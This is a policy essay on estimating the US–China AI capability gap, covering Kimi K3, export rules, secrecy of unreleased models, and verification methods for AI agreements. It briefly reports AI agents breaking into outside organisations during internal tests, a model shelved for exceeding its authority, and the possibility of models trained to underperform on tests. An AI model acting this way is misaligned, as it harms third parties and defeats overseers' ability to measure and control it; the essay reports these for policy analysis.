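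Part of the apparent leap comes from the way a lag changes between releases. A released model does not improve by itself, so a country's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, when the lag drops suddenly. If CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 applied at its release in mid-June, China was about seven months behind on 15 July. A new model with a lag of between four and a half and six months would have reduced the gap by one to two and a half months at once. This calculation combines two different measures and is only a rough guide, but it shows how a country can seem to race ahead on the day of a release while the average gap changes slowly. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Kimi K3 a very good model that was about where he would have expected it on the curve.

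### Why good estimates did not prevent the alarm

The public evidence about Kimi K3 still did not show how Moonshot had made it. On 23 July a White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models. Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had servers with Nvidia's latest GB300 chips and access to more computing power in Thailand. Moonshot denied distilling American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. In an interview with Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Kimi K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. Training on Claude's answers could cause this, but so might training on text copied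 from the internet.

If the accusations are true, Moonshot had computing power that would not appear in any count of legal chip sales. Officials who had relied on export controls would have had good reason to be surprised. But this does not explain why people thought the American lead had vanished, because they could measure how a model compared with others without knowing how its developer trained it.

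People knew about CAISI's estimate in July 2026, and the Axios article that announced the end of the American lead cited it. Many set it aside after seeing a leaderboard, before anyone had tested Kimi K3 thoroughly. Some American decision-makers overreacted to this single result even though they had a roughly correct estimate. In early 2025, by contrast, they had underestimated China, partly because they had not read what its engineers were publishing.

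Some people also had reasons to play up Kimi K3. Sacks used it to argue for light regulation of American AI companies. Thezvi, who opposes that position, complains that many commentators want another DeepSeek moment to support arguments they already hold. He lists ten earlier releases or events since R1 that could have caused the same reaction, including GLM-5.2 and several Kimi and DeepSeek models. An official who hears repeated alarms may start to ignore them, or may conclude that China must be about to take the lead. Either response makes it harder to notice a real change in the trend.

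The government responded forcefully to Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips. But the planning assumption held. After the tests, McGuire still estimated that China was around six to eight months behind. He read the joint assessment as implying a gap of about six months in hacking, though its published text gives no figure in months. Since no core assumption failed, Kimi K3 was not a strategic surprise by Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition.

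An official channel could have helped a little more here than with DeepSeek. If Moonshot had let the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before its release, the institutes could have published their results on 16 July, before the alarming headlines, instead of a week later. Moonshot could have arranged this with them directly, without Beijing's involvement. Thezvi notes that the company did not submit the model to the White House's voluntary 30-day pre-release review.

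The Chinese government's contribution was a Ministry of Commerce statement. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the statement as Beijing's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot. Washington would have learned nothing more from the same denial sent privately through an official channel. Access to Moonshot's training records or to the servers in Thailand might have settled the dispute.

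## What stays unpublished, and how openness can be withdrawn

DeepSeek and Moonshot wanted outsiders to notice their models, so they made plenty of evidence about them public. Public information gives early and full warning only if a rival's most important models are released as openly and governments continue to allow such releases. In 2026, developers kept several of the strongest models in-house or offered them only to a few chosen customers, and the US and Chinese governments both moved to limit foreign access to advanced AI.

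### Models that outsiders cannot use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it out of general release. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that the company offered the model to selected organisations for defensive security work. Outsiders still learned roughly how strong it was from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which described it as a step up from earlier frontier models, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

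A Chinese institute could read that evaluation but could not repeat it. Outlook India, citing a Reuters report from July, writes that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find software weaknesses and attack Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should build an equivalent. Knowing that Mythos existed and was good at hacking seems to have made Chinese officials more anxious.

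OpenAI revealed less about an unreleased model that it used for mathematics, but outsiders could check more of what it revealed. In September 2026 the company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

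Mathematicians could therefore confirm from the manuscripts, without using the model, that it had proved certain theorems. This established a minimum for its ability in one field. The mathematicians could not tell how many problems it had failed to solve, how much computing each success had needed, or how good it was at anything else.

Outsiders knew least about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. The report is useful, but it describes one fault and gives no measure of the model's ability. The comparisons Alibaba published for its new model in November used GPT-6.1-Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

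A model can also affect other people before its developer sells it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, having carried out the attack during an internal test. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that two of its named models and a third, internal one had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The public learned of that first break-in at least three months after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know the cause of the Hugging Face attack for a week, so no channel between governments could have reported it on the day.

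Laboratories can also use unreleased models in their own research. If such a model helps its developer build the next one faster, the developer benefits months before any public score changes, and outsiders will see only that the next model is better than the trend predicted.

State and military projects are harder still to follow, because nobody running them needs to attract customers. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The draft implies that Beijing expects Chinese developers to build such agents, but does not reveal how capable they are. In the United States, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* quotes Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan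 Center for Justice. He thinks that putting the director of national intelligence and a senior Pentagon official on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force shows that the administration treats model safety as a matter for secrecy. Satellite images would reveal little about these projects, because a military training run looks the same from above as a commercial one.

### Why developers publish some things and hide others

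*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines a similar choice about secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability may give a government influence over a rival, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. Green and Long argue that revealing makes more sense when the government has other ways to do the same job, or when the rival can do little in response.

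Their argument fits hacking well. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a rival's network, the flaw is useful only until the rival repairs it, so a government has good reason to keep its list of flaws secret. It loses much less by revealing that it has a model that can find them, and doing so may deter an attack. Publishing a developer's score in school mathematics gives a rival nothing to repair, which is one reason to expect fuller publication of mathematics results than of hacking results.

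Companies mostly have customers and investors in mind, and usually want to publish strengths and leave out weaknesses. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this may not work. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. Those with the best goods will do so, and buyers will assume that everyone who stays silent has something worse. The sellers with the next-best goods then gain by speaking up, and so on down, until only those with the worst goods have any reason to keep quiet. Readers should therefore treat a missing test score as bad news. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both did badly on kinds of test their developers had left out.

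Silence is harder to interpret when a developer may want to hide a strength as well as a weakness. A laboratory that publishes no hacking scores may have a poor model, or it may have one good enough to worry its own government. A foreign analyst who took silence as a sign of poor results would underestimate the second laboratory, which matters more.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about making their models and about the effects of using them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues. The team had changed some of the questions and the companies covered, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and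 what happened after release.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were publishing weights, scored 32 and 26 on that edition. Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed, scored 46 and 35. A company that publishes weights can therefore disclose less overall than one that keeps its best models closed.

### American limits on access

Until June 2026, the main limits on American models came from the companies that made them. In March, for example, Anthropic added code to its programming tool Claude Code to detect users in China or with links to Chinese laboratories, because it wanted to prevent distillation. After a developer found the code, Anthropic said it would remove it. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

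In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Outlook India reports that the order led to temporary shutdowns worldwide, because it was impossible to check every user's location at once. The government eased the limits on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July it still restricted Mythos to selected American organisations. It also asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, for evaluation.

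CAISI had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the agency seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made the decision among themselves. A foreign government that had relied on Fable lost access, and later regained it, for reasons that no technical forecast would have predicted.

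### China's draft export rules

Over the following weeks Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing its own limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Outlook India, the talks covered closed models, open weights and possibly future models. Officials also suggested punishing the theft or leak of proprietary AI systems under national security law. Leaks are part of the public record, so such penalties could shrink it even if companies kept publishing weights. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The News International that China would have to accept, as Washington already had, that some models will become dangerous.

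On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The report ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft closely. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture design or training methods of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

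- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

No Chinese model would meet the compute threshold yet, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold. The ranking threshold could cover many more, because the draft does not name a ranking body and a model might qualify on one narrow measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter threshold more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data". China's cyberspace regulator uses that term for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy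 or public safety.

The draft rules would exempt technology that is already public, whether as weights or in the research literature, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. Foreign testers could therefore still measure an export-controlled model's abilities, but without the control over the test that open weights give them.

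The draft may also change what developers choose to reveal. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would be exempt, so foreign governments might learn more than usual in the short run. Later, a laboratory might keep its models just under 2 trillion parameters, or avoid submitting a model to leaderboards where a high place would bring it under the rules. Avoiding leaderboards is an inference from the draft's wording, and no company is known to have done it, but it would weaken the rankings that foreign analysts use to judge how close China is to catching up.

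Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, including exports already under way. In ChinaTalk's view, the ministry is collecting data to decide later what to license. If so, Beijing will know more about Chinese laboratories' models than it probably knew about R1 before January 2025.

### The approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax, and the closing of Qwen

Six days after the draft appeared, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and the procedures for publishing their models as open source and authorising their use overseas. According to the Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), the account also said that companies could carry on with business as usual. The post, meant to reassure foreign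 customers, did not specify which models had approval, but it did show that two of China's best-known open-weight developers had put their releases through a government procedure. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, though it promised open weights for smaller versions. The model's 2.4 trillion parameters exceed the draft's threshold, but Alibaba sells access through an API, which the draft exempts. Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 points in coding, slightly ahead of two leading American models, GPT-6.1-Sol (75.2) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2). According to Mint, nobody had independently verified those figures.

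Alibaba's decision to launch Qwen4-Max without open weights is weak evidence that the draft rules are making Chinese AI less open. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had already kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. A company can also earn more from a model that customers cannot run themselves.

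The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson link it to a wider change in which Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the offensive hacking skills of new models. But Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for security reviews in August, two months before the draft, so developers had their own worries about hacking or were responding to earlier signals from officials. The month-long public comment period ended in mid-November, and no final version appears to have come out by late November 2026.

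### What CAISI still publishes

Public information about Chinese models also depends on an American agency, CAISI, being allowed to publish its tests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, citing its work on DeepSeek as an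 example of its value.

The pause can't have covered everything for long. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and the joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July. Both models are Chinese. The pause may have applied only to American models, or officials may have lifted it within a month, but the government has not said which.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint in a letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025, the agency was supposed to research these topics and publish the results "as appropriate".

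The published record partly supports him. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 tested how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. None of the nine benchmarks in its V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026 measured this, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. If the omission started with V4 Pro, it came before the reported pause in June. The record cannot show whether CAISI stopped running these tests or stopped publishing the results. Khanna's letter also mentions reports that the government had blocked CAISI from publishing its model assessments altogether, yet it quotes the Kimi K3 assessment, which came out after the alleged block.

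The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The agency has since published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, which invites comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Such guidance does not show how good a particular model is.

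According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House also declined to give a nonprofit key documents on its voluntary AI testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

American officials with the right clearance may lose little from any of this, since they can read classified results, but everyone else loses more. Congress, investors and allied governments reacted to Kimi K3 partly on the basis of leaderboards, and the joint test was the best corrective they had. Beijing also loses a source, because CAISI's comparisons included American models that CAISI had tested without their usual filters. UK AISI has continued to publish, and its July comparison of open and closed models in hacking gives some protection if CAISI stops publishing, though UK AISI also depends on a government's permission.

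### Does commercial rivalry keep models public?

Defenders of the redundancy argument can answer that most of these restrictions delay publication rather than prevent it. AI companies need customers, and an unreleased model loses value as rivals catch up. Fable returned to foreign users, DeepSeek and MiniMax got their approvals, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max while keeping the weights private. On this view, a government that waits a few months will see nearly everything that matters.

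The weight of that reply depends on how the delays compare with the lag that governments are trying to measure. Suppose each side's developers hold their best models for some time before release. If analysts compare release dates,

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay,

where the true lag compares the dates on which each side first had a model of a given ability. Equal delays cancel out, so secrecy on both sides does no harm to the estimate. Unequal delays shift it by their difference. The table assumes a public lag of six months.

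| American delay | Chinese delay | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 12 months |

The bottom row resembles the situation in hacking, because Mythos Preview was still unavailable to the general public seven months after its announcement. Analysts can correct for that delay, since Anthropic announced the model and UK AISI published results. They have less public information about Chinese laboratories. If the Chinese delay is between zero and four months and the American delay is one month, the true lag could be anywhere from three to seven months. An American government that would slow down only with a lead of more than six months could not tell from public sources whether its lead was that long.

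The reply is mostly right for general abilities, such as coding and answering questions, where companies compete fiercely and delays are probably short on both sides. It is weaker for hacking, where both governments now give developers reasons to hold back, and it does not apply to a state project with no customers.

Companies may also lose their competitive reasons to release open weights. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies, following closely behind the American frontier, gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained users and trust. A Chinese company that took the lead would have less need to win trust this way, and the leading American companies already keep their best models closed.

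## What official channels can supply that public sources cannot

The last premise of the redundancy argument is that an official channel would carry only information that is already public. If so, gaps in what outsiders know about unreleased models are no reason to build one, because it would have the same gaps. The premise has become easier to believe as public sources have improved. Larkin (2016), a US Air Force colonel, expected commercial satellites, smartphones and crowdsourced data to bring an "unprecedented level of transparency" to world affairs within a decade.

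In arms control, governments have long used official channels alongside satellites, spies and newspapers, which makes it a good test of what official channels add. Those channels have given governments access to things a rival was hiding, confirmation that something was not happening, evidence that both sides accepted, and statements they could hold each other to. Public sources sometimes did nearly as well.

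### Access to what is hidden

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, according to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). The group was right about the location of Natanz but mistook an enrichment plant for one that would make nuclear fuel. An enrichment plant uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the proportion of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It is much more sensitive than a fuel plant because it can produce material for bombs as well as reactors.

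The case of Natanz gives the redundancy argument some support, because outsiders knew the site's purpose before any inspector had been inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, worked it out in autumn 2002 from commercial satellite images and information from its member states, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group. In December the institute published satellite images of the site, and one of its analysts told CNN that it was a centrifuge plant. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis cites reports that American intelligence had been watching the site for about a year and had given the IAEA its coordinates before the exiles' press conference.

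Analysts could also estimate the plant's size. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, measured two underground halls totalling more than 60,000 square metres. They calculated that the halls could hold some 50,000 centrifuges at about one square metre each. Iran gave the IAEA a figure of more than 50,000, but the public estimate came out three weeks after the IAEA's first visit and may not have been independent.

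Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited Natanz in February 2003, four months later than planned. Iran first declared the two enrichment plants there to the agency during the visit, according to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In buildings with almost no windows, his team saw about 160 centrifuges running together and parts for another 1,000. The site was more advanced than the agency had realised, according to the Arms Control Association. An American official told the association that the centrifuges contained no uranium. Satellites could not have shown that the centrifuges were running or that they were empty, and both facts mattered for judging how soon Iran could enrich.

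Natanz also shows that the value of an official channel depends on when its rules require disclosure. Until February 2003, Iran had to give the IAEA design information about a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so it could legally build for years without telling anyone. Iran then accepted a stricter rule that required notice as soon as it decided to build. Similarly, requiring governments to report an AI model when its developer releases it would be redundant, but requiring a report when training begins, or when the developer's staff start to use the model, could give months of warning.

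The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has produced several detailed proposals for official channels. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal AI systems are. Reports on internal systems would address the uncertainty that release dates leave. If Washington knew only that Chinese laboratories held back their best models for between zero and four months, accurate reports could replace that range with a date.

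The reports would need checking. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that developers could start reporting their own test results within a year, but that the reports alone would provide "very little confidence". Letting a rival's experts run the tests would be closer to an inspection. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that a government institute can measure a foreign company's restricted model, though Britain is an ally of the United States rather than a rival.

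### Confirmation that something is not happening

Suppose two governments have agreed not to train any model above a certain size, and neither has seen signs of a breach. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they would be to notice one. If p is the probability of a forbidden run before anyone looks, and d is the chance that outsiders would detect one, then

P(forbidden run | no sign of one) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

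If there is a 20% chance that a forbidden training run is under way, and outsiders would detect such a run 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 15%. If they would detect it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. A developer that wanted to hide a run would not publish a paper about it or release the model, and in satellite images the run would look like any other work in the data centre. A lack of public evidence would therefore give little reassurance about a country with many chips. For a country with too few chips to carry out the run, public estimates of its computing power might be enough.

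Natanz is a precedent here too. In November 2004 Iran suspended uranium enrichment under a deal with France, Britain and Germany. Diplomats told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that an IAEA team visited the underground plant the following June and confirmed that no work on producing uranium fuel was under way. The diplomats also said, according to another Dawn report, that Iran had kept to the letter of its promise while quietly continuing construction. Satellites could show the construction but not whether centrifuges under a thick roof were idle, which was what the Europeans wanted to know.

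IAEA inspectors could vouch only for the places they visited. In 2003 the agency's governing board urged Iran to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, so that the agency could offer credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors under an AI agreement would likewise have to check the known data centres and make sure that no important ones are missing from the list.

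*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement that MIRI would like the United States and China to lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

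Scher and Thiergart would find the chips by tracking them from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. It is harder to show that known chips are not being used for something forbidden. Under what they call compute accounting, a data centre's operator records how its chips have been used, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for a breach.

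How much the inspectors must verify depends on the limit. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which it achieves a third. One chip then does about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run that reached the limit in the MIRI draft would take

10²⁴ ÷ (2.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 35,000 chip-days.

The site has 3 million chip-days a month, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99% of them to rule out a breach. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a breach would take the entire site about five weeks, so it would be much easier to rule out. A strict limit may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to check.

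Operators' records can also mislead without containing an obvious lie. Developers often make chips repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. An operator could claim that its chips were repeating calculations when they were training something else. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code and the model's parameters.

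Another method would not require inspectors to see the code. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, because each group shares its proposed adjustments to the parameters. For a model the size of V3, one set of adjustments contains 671 billion numbers, while a long answer to a user is only a few thousand characters. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The restriction would hamper legitimate services that handle images and video, and better methods for training over slow connections could defeat it.

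Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to get each method ready:

| Method | What it could confirm | Feasibility | Time needed, from late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips during physical inspections | The declared chips are still there | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Staff know of no breach | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | A site is not doing a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
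| Locating chips by how fast they answer signals | Chips have not moved far | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | Chips did what the operator claimed | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware beside each chip | Chips are doing only permitted work | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

According to the catalogue, most of its methods were not ready, but inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. Scher and colleagues could therefore claim a year later that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, though they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. In 2026, Barnett still wrote that chip-monitoring mechanisms had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. The "under 1 year" estimates describe what determined governments could do,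 and no two rival governments appear to have tried.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper from outside MIRI, describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup. Export controls already give Washington a reason to check where chips are, and the paper suggests using them to try out methods for a later international agreement. Researchers disagree about how much control such an agreement needs. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), five include tamper-proof cameras, but only one would gather chips into monitored facilities.

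None of this solves the problem of undeclared sites. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), large clusters of chips would probably be known and monitored under an agreement, but a cheat might have small secret data centres. A cluster of 16 chips would need about six years to do 10²⁴ operations. One hundred such clusters could do it in about three weeks if they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, which they currently can't. Better algorithms would also help a cheat. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters.

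An official channel could make a hidden breach harder and more expensive, but it could not prove that none existed. Public sources provide even weaker evidence that there is no breach. Of the four kinds of information, confirmation that something is not happening gives the clearest reason to think official channels would carry something new.

### Evidence that both sides accept

The Treaty on Open Skies was partly meant to provide evidence that several governments could use together. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). By October 2019 its members had carried out about 1,500 flights over one another's territory. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs explains in *Turbulence in arms control* that members certify the equipment, officers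 from the observed country can be on board, and all members can obtain the images.

Critics of the Open Skies Treaty thought satellites had made it obsolete. The German research institute SWP reports the argument that the United States could get better results from its satellites, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, agrees that satellite images are often as good or better. The treaty allowed cameras to show details as small as about 30 centimetres, and by 2020 private companies were selling satellite images of similar quality. If the only question is what Washington could see, Open Skies supports the argument that official transparency is redundant.

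The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left on 22 November, despite objections from allies and President-elect Joe Biden, according to Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*. The main reasons it gave concerned Russia's conduct, not satellites. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the treaty had "fueled distrust" and accused Russia of restricting flights over its territory and of apparently using its own flights to help plan attacks on American and European infrastructure, according to the Arms Control Association. Allies, former officials and members of Congress disputed his reasoning. Still, an official channel can give rivals something new to quarrel about, because they have to agree on its rules, which they don't have to do to read public sources.

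Defenders of the treaty replied that most members did not have America's satellites. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, called the flights those countries' "only means" of getting timely overhead images, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Commercial images have since weakened this argument, but a government that buys them depends on a foreign supplier. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government system.

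The Wilson Quarterly (2021) argues that the treaty's greatest value may have been regular contact between Russian and NATO officers on the same aircraft, which satellites cannot provide. Governments could also use images from the flights openly. Woolf notes in *The Open Skies Treaty* that Ukraine invited flights in 2014 to help monitor the area along its border with Russia. Members also flew over Russia 22 times during the first phase of the war. American officials may have had sharper pictures from secret satellites, but showing them could have revealed how good the satellites were.

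After the United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, it no longer shared data from other members' flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia then decided to leave too. President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June 2021, and the Congressional Research Service expected Russia's withdrawal to take effect that December. The United States may have lost few useful pictures by leaving, but the remaining treaty no longer covered the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

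### Why it matters that both sides know

An image taken from an aircraft with Russian officers on board also creates what game theorists call common knowledge, which a secret satellite picture does not. The Americans and the Russians both know what the aircraft photographed, each side knows that the other knows, and so on.

In a hypothetical example, laboratories in the United States and China are both working on a new kind of AI system. Each government has privately tested its own system and found that the technology is dangerous. Both would now rather stop together than race, but for each, stopping alone is the worst outcome. The numbers below show how much each government likes each result, with its own score first.

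| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington thinks Beijing will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 4q to Washington on average. Continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Washington should therefore stop only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q is above two-thirds. The same is true for Beijing.

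Washington and Beijing have both discovered the danger, but neither knows whether the other has. Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing knows, and expects Beijing to keep racing if it doesn't. Because 60% is below the two-thirds Washington needs to stop, it keeps racing. Beijing reasons the same way about Washington and keeps racing too.

Now suppose a spy tells Washington that Beijing has discovered the danger. Beijing doesn't know about the spy, so it still thinks there is only a 60% chance that Washington knows, and it continues. Washington can work this out, so it continues as well. More secret intelligence on each side can leave the outcome unchanged.

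If the two governments run the test together, each sees the result and knows the other has seen it. Each can then reasonably expect the other to stop. Either might still continue, because continuing is the better choice for a government that expects its rival to continue. If each side gained by racing while the other stopped, the governments would also need some way to detect cheating.

A public announcement can also create common knowledge if both sides believe it. When CAISI publishes a low score for a Chinese model, everyone knows about the score, but Beijing may reject it because it comes from a rival government's agency. Open weights reduce this problem because a Chinese institute can run the same public benchmark on the same model and check the result. Public tests can therefore provide much of what a joint test would for released open-weight models, but the two sides need some way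 to test closed and unreleased models together.

Both states would have to be confident that they were testing the right model, that neither could steal the other's secrets, and that the questions measured something important. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the model. Inspectors could then compare the hash from the test with the hash from the model in use. Neither side would have to hand over its parameters or its questions.

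In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this method as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years. Nvidia's version of the technology on the H100 then worked with only one chip at a time and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. They doubted that current chips would be secure against a determined state. Testing also has problems that better chips will not solve. A developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, and testers may fail to find the prompts that bring out its full ability. Both governments might then agree on a score that understates the model's ability.

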